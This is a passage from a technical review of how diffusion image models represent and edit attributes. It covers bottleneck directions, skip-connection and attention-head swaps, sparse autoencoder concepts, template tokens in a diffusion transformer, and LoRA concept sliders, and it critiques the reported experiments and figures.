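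Automatic measures gave a less one-sided result. Over 100 images per attribute, Asyrp had the higher directional CLIP similarity for all eight attributes. For all five facial attributes, DiffusionCLIP had the higher segmentation consistency, which measures how well regions such as hair and skin keep their shape and place. For "Pixar", DiffusionCLIP scored 89.91 per cent and Asyrp 76.51 per cent. Kwon and colleagues reply that their edits make structural changes that the attribute requires. That is convincing for a Pixar character, whose face has different proportions, but less so for "tanned", where DiffusionCLIP led by 92.85 to 85.71 per cent, because a tan should not change the shape of a face.

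### Directions without a text description

These experiments use CLIP in both the training loss and the similarity score. Haas and colleagues found directions in an unprompted face model without using CLIP. This is better evidence that the diffusion model itself organises the bottleneck by meaning.

One method applies principal component analysis to the bottleneck activations of many random faces, separately for each denoising step. Several of the main directions corresponded to pose, gender, age or smiling. Shifting the activations by the same distance in random directions changed the faces only slightly.

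These directions describe large differences between faces, so Haas and colleagues used another method for local details. They examined the Jacobian

J_t = ∂ε_θ(x_t, h_t) / ∂h_t

which describes how the noise prediction responds to small changes in the bottleneck of one image. Its main right singular vectors are the bottleneck changes that alter the prediction most. The full matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries, so they found the vectors by repeated multiplication, without ever storing it. (A related calculation carries bottleneck directions back to the noisy image.) The resulting vectors opened or closed the eyes and raised the eyebrows. A vector found on one face had similar effects on others, and a mask could restrict the search to a chosen region such as the mouth.

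Their remaining method uses labelled examples. A classifier scored generated faces on 40 attributes, and the direction for an attribute was the average difference between faces that had it and faces that did not:

v = (1/n) · Σ (q_i⁺ − q_i⁻)

Here q can be either the bottleneck activations or the initial noise x_T, which allows a direct comparison. A smile direction in the bottleneck stabilised after a few labelled examples, while a similar result in x_T took more than 200. This indicates that the initial noise also has a usable average direction for smiling, but that it is much harder to estimate. The comparison covers only one attribute and rests on example images.

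Directions from labelled examples also pick up correlations in the data. The direction for glasses made people look older. Haas and colleagues removed the overlap with an unwanted direction v_2 by projection:

v_{1⊥2} = v_1 − (⟨v_1, v_2⟩ / ‖v_2‖²) · v_2

When there were several unwanted directions, they removed them together. They then edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed.

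| Edit | Target change before projection | Largest side effect before | Target change after projection | Largest side effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

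Before projection, three of the five edits changed another attribute more than their own target. Projection corrected this in every case, but it did not always isolate the target attribute. For glasses, the side effect on age fell from 0.68 to 0.13, but the one on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Making two vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that their effects on the image are independent. The scores are also rough. The change in gender was 0.66 for four of the five original directions, which looks more like a ceiling in the measure than four equal effects.

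Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find many directions at once. During training, the network shifts an image by a random amount along one of its candidate directions, and a second network predicts the direction and the amount from the images before and after. This favours directions with clearly different effects, whether or not those effects are meaningful to people. On faces, the second network identified the correct one of 256 directions 93 per cent of the time.

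Human assessors were stricter, approving a direction only if its effect was smooth, consistent across eight examples and easy to interpret. On average, they approved 52 per cent of directions for handwritten digits, 36 per cent for anime faces, 31 per cent for dogs and 28 per cent for photographs of faces. Zhang and colleagues deliberately allowed for more directions than they expected to be meaningful, so these figures do not measure how much of the bottleneck is interpretable. But a direction can evidently have a distinct and repeatable effect without matching an attribute that people would name.

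### Exchanging the whole bottleneck

Adding a vector to the bottleneck activations shows that they can control an attribute, but replacing all of them is a better test of what they determine. Haas and colleagues generated two faces, then regenerated them, swapping their bottleneck activations at every step and keeping all the random noise the same. High-level features such as gender swapped between the two images, but the backgrounds did not.

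Jeong and colleagues made similar replacements with inverted photographs, using the asymmetric update. The resulting images showed the person whose bottleneck features they had inserted, with the colours and background of the other photograph, but were badly distorted. They traced the distortion to a mismatch between the inserted features and the skip connections. In an ordinary run, images with a large bottleneck norm (the overall size of the activations) also tend to have a large norm in the matching skip connection, especially early in sampling. This correlation is close to zero when the bottleneck and skip connection features come from different images.

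They therefore turned the original bottleneck gradually towards the inserted one, using the spherical interpolation described for seeds and keeping its norm unchanged. On faces, adding the two bottlenecks gave an FID of 49.94, mixing them along a straight line gave 36.89, and the rotation gave 32.09. Raising the inserted bottleneck's share in each mixture above 0.6 reduced quality without making the result more like the inserted person.

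Fifty participants then judged, for 100 mixed faces, which photograph each feature had come from.

| Feature | From the inserted bottleneck | From the other photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 94.37% | 5.63% |
| Jaw line | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Nose | 71.94% | 28.06% |
| Expression | 63.27% | 36.73% |
| Eyes | 56.43% | 43.57% |
| Make-up | 9.30% | 90.60% |
| Skin colour | 5.85% | 94.15% |
| Hair colour | 4.26% | 95.74% |

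The bottleneck mainly affected shape, while colour came from the starting noise and the skip connections. Expression, which includes smiling, followed the inserted bottleneck in only 63 per cent of judgements. Smiles are easy to add through the bottleneck, but other parts of the network also seem to carry information about them.

The percentages are for a mixture, not a complete replacement, and another step in Jeong and colleagues' full method makes them harder to interpret. After inserting the bottleneck, the method adjusts the noisy image x_t to recover features of the original photograph, and they give make-up and hair colour as examples. If the judged images included this adjustment, it would explain part of the sharp division between shape and colour.

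The link between norms also bears on simple additive edits. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a multiple λ of a shift changes the squared norm of the bottleneck to

‖h_t + λΔh_t‖² = ‖h_t‖² + 2λ⟨h_t, Δh_t⟩ + λ²‖Δh_t‖²

Even a shift perpendicular to h_t makes the bottleneck vector longer, and the last term grows with the square of λ, so large edits are the most likely to create a mismatch with the skip connections. Their method instead rotates the bottleneck vector in a direction that a network predicts for each image and step. It takes the meaning of its edits from StyleGAN2, an older image generator with well-studied controls. They report that the method gives better image quality and fewer unwanted changes than the methods they compared it with. If the best direction varies with the image, a single vector for all faces is only a useful approximation.

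### Which models this evidence covers

Nearly all of these experiments used models that take no prompt and were each trained on one kind of image. Kwon and colleagues edited painted portraits and photographs of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. Haas and colleagues worked mainly with faces, and the directions their unsupervised methods found for churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret. Jeong and colleagues also tried their method on Stable Diffusion and found a similar but less clear pattern.

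Haas and colleagues suggest that directions work well for faces because the pictures are aligned, with the mouth always in about the same place. A bottleneck of 8 by 8 positions divides a 256-pixel image into squares 32 pixels wide, so a fixed shift can change the same few squares in every face. Pictures of churches and bedrooms have no common layout, so a shift that works on one may affect the wrong part of another.

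Even the content represented in the bottleneck depends on what the model has learned to generate. When Jeong and colleagues took bottleneck features from a picture unlike the training images and mixed them into another picture, the result was completely distorted. They concluded that the bottleneck is not a universal representation of content.

Kwon and colleagues found a related limit in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects. They could turn pictures into apples, burgers or school buses, but the bottleneck did not group images neatly by class. A single orange, several oranges, a cut orange and an orange segment all had different representations. To find a usable direction, they first had to collect similar images and train the shift on those.

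## Skip connections, attention layers and models without a bottleneck

When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces, high-level features such as gender were swapped too. In Stable Diffusion, the same swap barely changes the image. Researchers can still infer much about the prompt from Stable Diffusion's bottleneck activations, and some have edited images by adding vectors to them. Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so the meaning in their images must depend on other parts of the network.

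### Swapping one group of layers at a time

Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, copied features from one image's generation into another's, one part of Stable Diffusion's U-Net at a time. They generated image A and stored the network's features at every step. They then ran the network again from the same initial noise with a different prompt, which would normally give image B, and replaced some of the new run's features with those stored from A. Because both runs start from the same noise, any difference between A and B comes from the prompts.

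The U-Net has twelve skip connections, which the table numbers outwards from the bottleneck.

| Features taken from A | Effect on B |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | "almost imperceptible" |
| Skip connections 1–3 | limited |
| Skip connections 4–6 | A's layout with B's colours and textures |
| Skip connections 7–9 | random distortions |
| Skip connections 10–12 | similar to blending the pixels of A and B |

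In one example, image A shows an elephant on the savannah and image B shows a zebra. Replacing connections 4 to 6 produced the elephant's outline with the zebra's stripes, on A's savannah but in B's colours. Connection 4 alone transferred only the animal's structure. Connection 5 alone had almost no effect, but together with connection 4 it determined the layout of the whole picture, so testing each connection only by itself would have missed its role.

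Schaerf and colleagues conclude that these skip connections carry content (the structure of objects), while the main path carries style (their colours, textures and patterns). Under this division, both carry some of the meaning, since an animal's outline and its stripes both help a viewer identify it.

Some measurements support the claimed role of connection 5. In a style transfer test, keeping connection 4 from the original image gave an LPIPS of 0.67 and a CLIP score of 28.55 for the new style. Keeping both connections 4 and 5 lowered these to 0.57 and 26.27, so the output was closer to the original image and matched the new style less well. Only example images support the result for the bottleneck.

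Connection 4 holds 1,280 × 16 × 16 = 327,680 values, four times as many as the bottleneck, but much of this is repetition. When Schaerf and colleagues plotted the connection's 1,280 channels as small pictures, over 90 per cent showed the same shape, with different average brightness or with light and dark reversed. Replacing the whole connection therefore replaces every copy of the layout.

During a bottleneck swap, the half of the U-Net that enlarges the features still receives B's prompt through its cross-attention layers and B's features through the skip connections. Both counteract the features inserted at the bottleneck. The face models in the earlier experiments also had skip connections, but they had no prompt that could restore the original subject. Giving A's prompt to the enlarging half during the swap would show how much of this effect comes from the text.

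The timing of the swap also matters. Sampling counts down from step 1,000, and Schaerf and colleagues found that the first 150 steps had little influence on the result and the last 150 only refined it. The skip connections determined the foreground object during the first 500 steps and the background during the last 500. If the swap stopped early, B's own background returned.

### Reading prompts from the bottleneck

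In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) compared the bottleneck activations that Stable Diffusion produces for different prompts with the same seed. They developed the method further in *SCALEX* (2025). Activations from ordinary denoising were noisy and inconsistent between steps, so they added a published LoRA that adapts the model to predict the finished image in a single step, and recorded the bottleneck only at the first step.

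One application measures which gender the model assumes for a profession. Let h_0 be the bottleneck for a prompt about a doctor, and h_f and h_m the bottlenecks for the same prompt about a female and a male doctor. With d as the cosine distance, the measure is

Δ = d(h_f, h_0) − d(h_m, h_0)

A positive Δ means that the unmarked doctor is closer to the male one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Δ was −0.0003 for teachers and 0.0470 for pilots. When the prompt didn't specify gender, a CLIP classifier identified women in 58.33 per cent of the teacher images and 1.67 per cent of the pilot images. Across all ten professions, the correlation between Δ and the share of women, calculated from the published figures, is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL.

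The two papers report identical figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they should be counted as one result. Four of the 100 supposedly neutral prompts contain "his" or "her", which is a minor flaw. More importantly, the latent at the first step is pure noise, so the association between pilots and men could come entirely from the text encoder. The same objection applies to the noun probes. Computing the same distances on the prompt embedding would show how much the U-Net adds.

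Zeng and colleagues also edited images with these vectors. They subtracted the bottleneck activations for "a portrait of a man" from those for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference while the model generated a king, a farmer or a scientist. In their examples, each became a woman. The vectors also worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the LoRA. In *Decoding Diffusion*, they grouped the bottleneck activations of thousands of food captions and added group averages to "a photo of food". Adding one average produced a square plate, adding another produced a pot, and adding both produced a square pot.

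Many layers receive the prompt, so the bottleneck can hold a copy of its meaning even if swapping the bottleneck features has little effect on the image. In the terms introduced at the start, the bottleneck is readable without determining the attribute.

The edits are harder to reconcile with the swap. Suppose the model is generating "a portrait of a man" with bottleneck h_m, and an editor adds a multiple λ of the difference:

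h_m + λ · (h_w − h_m)

Here h_w is the bottleneck for "a portrait of a woman" with the same seed and noisy image. At λ = 1, the result is exactly h_w, so this edit is a bottleneck swap. If swaps are almost imperceptible, an edit of the same kind should need λ well above 1 to turn a man into a woman. Alternatively, changing the bottleneck may alter gender more easily than it alters whether an animal is an elephant or a zebra. Both sides show only example images, which cannot settle the question. Raising λ gradually from 1 for several attributes would show which explanation is right.

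### Where sparse autoencoders find concepts

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, did measure edits at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their tool is the sparse autoencoder, applied here to activations instead of gradients:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The input x is the change that an attention block makes to the 1,280 values at one grid position. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z, with k = 10 or 20 out of 5,120. Each column of W_dec is a concept vector, and the matching entry of z gives its strength at that position. Training under this restriction is meant to give each vector one recognisable concept. To name the concepts, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts, outlined the objects in them with other vision models,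 and recorded which objects coincided with which vectors.

They trained a separate autoencoder for each of three blocks at the beginning, middle and end of denoising. With the prompt present and k = 20, the bottleneck autoencoders explained 57 to 63 per cent of the variance in the activations. The remaining 37 to 43 per cent therefore lies outside the concepts they could study.

The layout of the picture could be partly predicted at the first step. For each noun in 5,000 new prompts, the researchers used the active concepts to predict the object's outline in the finished image. They scored each prediction by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover. Predictions from the bottleneck scored about 0.26, which for outlines of equal size means that they share about 41 per cent of their area. This score needs a baseline, because a prediction that covers the entire picture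 would also score 0.26 for an object that fills 26 per cent of it. Predictions were better from the neighbouring blocks, which have finer grids, and they improved until about the middle of denoising.

Tinaz and colleagues then tried to control the images. To move an object to one quarter of the picture, they added its concept vectors to that quarter of the bottleneck and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added the vector for a concept such as "cartoon" at every position. The table gives the results for ten objects and three styles. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount.

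| Stage of the edit | Object in the intended quarter | Successful style edits | Mean rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS of style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Guessing would put an object in the correct quarter 25 per cent of the time, so only early-stage edits moved objects reliably. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. The success rates for style overstate the effect, because a random edit would raise the similarity about half the time. Final-stage edits counted as successes in 78 per cent of cases, although they changed only minor textures.

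The early edits had to be very strong, with a strength setting of 4,000 for moving objects, compared with 400 in the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information about the original layout bypasses the edit through the skip connections and through the prompt-free run that guidance requires. This agrees with the weak effect of the bottleneck swap. An attribute can respond to a strong edit at the bottleneck even if the bottleneck's ordinary activations have little effect on it.

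They also conclude that the composition is final by the middle of denoising, but swapping skip connections in the second half still changed the background. The results probably differ because they edited the bottleneck, which leaves connections 4 and 5 intact, and these carry the layout on a grid twice as fine.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram applied sparse autoencoders to U-Net features from photographs instead of generated images. They added a little noise to each photograph, ran the U-Net once with an empty prompt, and recorded its features. They also trained small convolutional classifiers on the same features. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, these classifiers identified the breeds in a collection of cat and dog pictures with 69.97 per cent accuracy at the bottleneck and 88.61 per cent two blocks later in the enlarging half. The gap was much smaller on Caltech-101, a collection of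 very different objects such as ships and elephants.

The prompt was empty, so the text encoder could not supply the breed, and the U-Net's features must have preserved it from the picture. This limits the claim by Braunstein and colleagues that CLIP determines the meaning and the U-Net only displays it. However, the classifier has four convolutional layers, so it may do part of the recognition. The later block also has a finer grid and receives features through skip connections, which both help to separate breeds that share a body shape.

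Kim and colleagues averaged the features over all positions before training the autoencoders, which removes the advantage of a finer grid. They measured how closely each learned feature matched one class by taking the ten images that activated it most and computing the standard deviation of their class numbers. On this measure, the later block was again best for breeds (8.59, against 9.48 at the bottleneck), while the bottleneck was best for Caltech-101 (9.35, against 21.33). But class numbers are only labels, so renumbering the classes would change the result. For example, a feature that responds equally to classes 1 and 2 scores better than one that responds equally to classes 1 and 30. The classifier results do not depend on the numbering, and they also show that the best layer depends on how fine a distinction the task requires.

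### The decisive layers move between models

Layers that matter most in one model may matter little in another. Schaerf repeated the swapping experiment on several text-to-image models, inserting the features of one image into the generation of another at each layer in turn. In almost every model, she found some layers that controlled the structure of the image, others that controlled its content, and others that controlled colours and surface detail. But these layers were in different places:

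- In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, the most important layers come late in the shrinking half.
- In SDXL, they are the bottleneck and the first layers of the enlarging half.
- In Kandinsky, another text-to-image model, they are all in the enlarging half.
- Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which are transformers, show a similar division of labour without having two halves.

The evidence consists of example images and descriptions, so it establishes that the pattern varies better than it establishes exactly where each boundary lies.

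The term "bottleneck" also covers layers of very different sizes. *SCALEX* records 1,280 × 32 × 32 values for SDXL, sixteen times as many as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. At SDXL's usual image size of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each bottleneck position covers a square 32 pixels wide, the same as in Stable Diffusion's skip connection 4 and the bottleneck of the 256-pixel face models. Each position in Stable Diffusion's bottleneck covers a square 64 pixels wide. Grid size may therefore explain part of the difference between these models, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

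Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to emerge in other architectures, including transformers, because the denoising objective is the same. Schaerf's results do not contradict this, since two networks can learn the same concepts but compute them in different layers. However, researchers cannot assume that a vector which works at one model's bottleneck has a counterpart at another's, so they have to find the right layer again for each new model.

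### How a transformer mixes text and image

A diffusion transformer divides the latent into image tokens and passes them through a stack of equal-sized blocks. In the kind that Stable Diffusion 3 introduced, the text tokens pass through the same stack. Each block processes text and image with separate weights but joins them for attention:

Attention([Q_c; Q_z], [K_c; K_z], [V_c; V_z])

Here c stands for the text tokens, z for the image tokens, and the semicolon places one list after the other. Every token can attend to every other, so information can pass from image to text as well as from text to image. A U-Net with cross-attention uses the same prompt embedding at every layer, but in this kind of transformer each block changes the text tokens, and after a few blocks they can contain information about the image being generated.

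The method of *SCALEX* depends on a U-Net's bottleneck, and Zeng and colleagues leave its adaptation to transformers for future work. Transformer features can be informative without a bottleneck, however. In *Revelio*, the features of block 14 in a transformer called DiT identified 88.61 per cent of pet breeds, the same share as the best layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The autoencoder's features matched breeds more closely at block 14 than at the four other blocks tested, so the middle of the network was the most class-specific even without a bottleneck. DiT's features showed less clearly where things were in the image. The two models differ in training data as well as architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the transformer.

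### Template tokens that acquire meaning

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on a large text-to-image transformer. The experiments use Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a language model that also accepts images. Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a chat template before encoding it, then discards the part of the template before the prompt. Five template tokens remain after the prompt: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

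These template tokens are the same for every prompt, yet the image tokens attend to them heavily. For the prompt "An apple", the five template tokens received 23 per cent of the image tokens' attention on average, and the two prompt tokens received 2 per cent. Over 553 short prompts, the shares were 19 and 4.6 per cent. With prompts of about 82 tokens, the prompt received more attention in total, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each prompt token.

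The language model processes the template tokens after the prompt, so they could already contain a summary of it when they enter the transformer. To test this, the researchers averaged the template tokens' vectors over 100 prompts and replaced the original vectors with this average for 40 other prompts. The images were usually almost unchanged, with a median similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical features. In a few cases, the object, its colour or the number of objects changed, sometimes drastically, but classifier-free guidance largely prevented these failures. The template tokens evidently carry little of the prompt's meaning when they enter the transformer.

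The template tokens seem to acquire the prompt's meaning inside the transformer. Li and colleagues cut off these tokens' attention to the prompt, starting with the first block and adding later blocks in order, and the apple remained. When they instead cut off the tokens' attention to the image, the apple disappeared once the first two blocks were included. Doing this in the first block alone had little effect. They infer that the first block passes the prompt's meaning to the image tokens, and that the template tokens then read it from the image and hold it for the rest of the network. They call such tokens semantic registers.

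If so, template tokens behave like the padding in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and an attribute's position in the prompt embedding may be a poor guide to which text tokens hold it a few blocks later.

The blocking experiment has another possible explanation. The image tokens rely heavily on the template tokens, so badly distorting the template tokens might ruin the picture whether or not they hold the apple's identity. Cutting the template tokens off from the image is a severe change because it removes most of the tokens they normally attend to. A more decisive test is to insert template tokens from the middle of a run for "A banana" and check whether the apple becomes a banana.

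In a broader exchange of this kind, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of individual attention heads from a banana run into an apple run, a few heads at a time. The network has 1,440 heads, 24 in each of its 60 blocks. When they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the image shifted towards a portrait of a person, which the model also generates from an empty prompt, and no banana appeared. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, a banana appeared after they had copied about 18 per cent of the heads.

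This shows that a head's attention to the prompt is a poor guide to its effect on the image. It is weaker evidence that the identity is in the template tokens, because a head that attends little to the prompt may be attending to other parts of the image rather than to the template, and could transfer the banana directly.

A pruning test supports the same conclusion. The researchers switched off 288 heads during the last 80 per cent of denoising and measured accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear. The intact model scored 76.1 per cent.

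| 288 heads switched off | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those that attend most to the prompt | 75.5% |
| Those that attend most to the template | 69.6% |
| Random selection | 51.3% |

Removing the heads that attend to the template does more damage than removing those that attend to the prompt, but removing heads at random does far more damage than either. Li and colleagues describe another group of heads that attend almost entirely within the image and keep it coherent. Losing even a few of these breaks the picture into unrelated patches, and a random selection is likely to include some. The test doesn't fully support their claim that the heads attending to the prompt are causally inert, because they left the first 20 per cent of denoising untouched. They did so because this period fixes the object's identity, but that is also when attention to the prompt should matter most.

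A head's position in the stack also mattered. Of the roughly 270 heads that did most to turn the apple into a banana, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 96 in the next forty and 85 in the last ten. Copying only the first group changed the fruit cleanly, whether from apple to banana or the reverse. Copying the middle group changed almost nothing, though it was slightly larger, and copying the last group changed the fruit but left distortions. The tests used only one pair of prompts and a single denoising step, so it is unclear whether a smile or a person's age would depend on the same blocks.

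## Concept sliders and low-rank weight edits

A concept slider changes the trained network itself, unlike edits to the noise, the prompt or the bottleneck. It adds a small LoRA to the network's weights, and the user chooses how strongly the LoRA acts. Gandikota and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, mainly for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). It gives gradual control over attributes such as age and rust. However, an ordinary slider is trained only on the model's own responses to prompts, which limits what its success can show about the weights.

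### From a target distribution to a training target

Suppose a user wants to make people look older. Let c be the prompt "person", c₊ "old person" and c₋ "young person". Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution of images they would like the edited model to produce:

P*(x | c) ∝ P(x | c) · (P(c₊ | x) / P(c₋ | x))^η

Here P(x | c) is the probability that the original model generates image x from prompt c, and P(c₊ | x) is the probability that the description c₊ fits x. The new distribution still contains pictures of people, but those that fit "old person" better than "young person" become more likely. η sets the strength of this effect.

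A diffusion model does not compute P(c₊ | x) directly. Bayes' rule replaces it with quantities that the model does estimate:

P(c₊ | x) = P(x | c₊) · P(c₊) / P(x)

In the ratio for c₊ and c₋, P(x) cancels, and P(c₊) / P(c₋) is a constant that does not depend on the image. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x removes the constant:

∇ log P*(x | c) = ∇ log P(x | c) + η · (∇ log P(x | c₊) − ∇ log P(x | c₋))

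Each gradient points towards images that are more probable under one prompt. At a given noise level, the network's noise prediction is approximately this gradient multiplied by −√(1 − α_t). The factor is the same for every term, so the equation becomes a rule for noise predictions:

ε_target = ε_θ(x_t, c) + η · (ε_θ(x_t, c₊) − ε_θ(x_t, c₋))

The last step is approximate because the derivation concerns clean images, but the rule applies to noisy ones. Adding noise to a reweighted distribution does not generally give the same result as reweighting the noisy distributions. Classifier-free guidance uses the same approximation. Gandikota and colleagues describe their method as applying the idea of guidance during training instead of sampling.

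Training needs no images. The model with the slider attached partly denoises random noise under the prompt "person" to obtain x_t. The frozen original model then makes three predictions, one for each prompt, and the rule combines them into ε_target. Gradient descent adjusts the LoRA's two thin matrices until the edited model's prediction from "person" alone matches ε_target. The code's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Concept Sliders for Precise Control of Diffusion Models*, use rank 4 and η = 4 for an age slider. Replacing "person" with an empty prompt gives a slider that acts on any subject.

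### Preservation prompts and the strength setting

The contrast between "old person" and "young person" may include more than age. According to the same instructions, an age slider trained without precautions makes all old people male. Gandikota and colleagues therefore sum the contrast over several pairs of prompts, each naming a property to preserve, as in the earlier training target for prompt sliders. For gender, the sum includes "old woman" minus "young woman" and "old man" minus "young man". Both prompts in each pair state the same gender, so most of the shift towards men cancels out. The same method works for race, but it protects only the properties that someone has listed.

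After training, the user sets the strength α in W = W_0 + α · BA. Gandikota and colleagues report that raising α has the same effect as retraining with a larger η. A first-order expansion shows why this should hold for small edits. If Δ stands for the slider's change to all the weights, then

ε_{θ+αΔ}(x_t, c) ≈ ε_θ(x_t, c) + α · (∂ε_θ/∂θ) · Δ

Training at α = 1 fits the last term to η times the contrast between the prompts, and other values of α scale that term proportionally. The expansion is not guaranteed to be accurate when α is large or strongly negative. Gandikota and colleagues tested 15 sliders at 12 strengths each. When the attribute had an opposite, as with "expensive" and "cheap", the CLIP score changed by about the same amount in both directions. For attributes without an opposite, such as glasses, the negative range was limited because there is nothing to remove once a face has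 no glasses.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested different starting steps for the slider, at a fixed strength, over 2,500 images. Starting earlier increased both the change in CLIP score and the LPIPS distance from the original image. Starting between steps 750 and 850, counting down from 1,000, gave the best compromise, so the slider is typically off for the first 15 to 25 per cent of sampling. This delay weakens the edit, though a larger α can partly compensate.

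### The 2023 results

The table gives the 2023 results for SDXL at one positive strength per slider. Each cell shows the change in CLIP score, then LPIPS. The last column is a baseline that runs the original prompt for the first steps and then adds the model's prediction for a second prompt, such as "old person".

| Attribute | Concept slider | Prompt-to-Prompt | Added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
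| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rusty | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The slider has the lowest LPIPS in every row and the largest CLIP score change in all but the last. Its lead over the added prompt is large for age and negligible for the sky. The absolute values depend on the test. *Text Slider* re-measured concept sliders in 2025 and found a CLIP score change of only 2.01 for age in SDXL, with an LPIPS of 0.05. For curly hair, the change was 0.32 in SDXL and 2.13 in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

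Gandikota and colleagues then removed the preservation prompts and the low-rank constraint, one at a time. They also measured how often an age edit changed a person's apparent race or gender across 2,500 images.

| Method | CLIP score change | LPIPS | Share with changed race or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full concept slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without preservation prompts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
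| Without the low-rank constraint | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Added prompt | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Without preservation prompts, the age slider changed race or gender about as often as the two baselines, and its LPIPS was slightly higher. The baselines had no list of properties to preserve. The age slider's better isolation therefore seems to come mostly from the extra prompts, which a method that edits another part of the model could also use.

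The low-rank test is more directly about weights. When training could change the weight matrices freely, the age edit was weaker and altered more of the picture than with low-rank training. Reducing the edit strength would not have fixed this, since lowering LPIPS (the change in the picture) would normally reduce the CLIP score change (the strength of the age edit) even further. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that low-rank training finds the minimal subspace for a concept.

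That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The researchers set the rank to 4 in advance, which also reduced the number of trainable values, and having fewer values by itself discourages a network from learning irrelevant changes. Comparing the low-rank edit with an unconstrained edit of the same overall size, or with a sparse edit that has the same number of values, would separate these explanations.

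"Low rank" also applies to each matrix separately, and the network has many matrices. *Text Slider* reports that a concept slider has 2.91 million trainable values in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.32 million in SDXL. The first figure is about a third of one per cent of the number of weights in the U-Net, but 49 times the number of values in a whole prompt embedding. A prompt slider, which Sridhar and Vasconcelos train with nearly the same target, takes up 3 kilobytes, while a LoRA takes up at least 8,922.

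### What a prompt-trained slider copies

Every term in ε_target comes from the frozen model. Given the prompt "person", a slider that matched this target perfectly would produce the same prediction as combining the original model's predictions for three prompts. The model therefore already distinguishes old people from young ones before slider training begins, and the slider lets a user control that contrast with a single number.

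*FreeSliders* confirms this by computing the formula from the frozen model at each sampling step, without a LoRA. *Text Slider* uses a similar contrast but leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged. It trains a LoRA in the text encoder so that the embedding of "person" moves by the difference between the embeddings of "old person" and "young person". In SDXL, this changed CLIP scores more than a concept slider did for all four attributes tested, including 3.83 against 0.90 for a smile, although LPIPS was equal or higher.

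When researchers train a slider, gradient descent reduces the error by changing only the layers where they attached a LoRA. If they had attached it to other layers, the change might have ended up there instead. A successful age slider in the U-Net is therefore no evidence that the model stored age in the edited weights.

The slider provides evidence of control. It also shows that one fixed change to the weights can imitate the contrast for many seeds and related prompts. For example, a slider trained on "person" also works for "doctor" and "barista". The weight change is close to a global direction only in the sense that it works widely, and the shift it causes in the activations can still differ from one image to the next.

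Gandikota and colleagues also trained a slider to repair hands, moving from "poorly drawn hands" towards "realistic hands, five fingers". Raters found distorted hands in 62 per cent of 150 ordinary SDXL images and in 22 per cent of 150 images made with the slider. They see this as a hidden ability in the model's parameters. The model must have this ability, because the training target came from it. But the comparison did not include ordinary SDXL images made with the slider's training words in the prompt, so it does not show how much of the improvement required a change to the weights.

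### Combining sliders and discovering them automatically

Users can apply several sliders together by adding their weight changes:

W = W_0 + α_1 · B_1A_1 + α_2 · B_2A_2 + …

Gandikota and colleagues state that over 50 sliders can be combined without loss of image quality, and they show image series in which up to 50 are added one by one. The prompts behind these sliders contained far more than the 77 tokens that fit into one SDXL prompt. Fifty rank-4 changes have a combined rank of at most 200, so a matrix with 1,280 rows and columns has ample room for them to be separate. Their effects may still interfere, though, and nobody measured whether a slider has the same effect among dozens of others as it does alone. Even a single slider can introduce associated changes. The "fine dining" slider made portions smaller, and the one for "delightful" weather sometimes added festive decorations.

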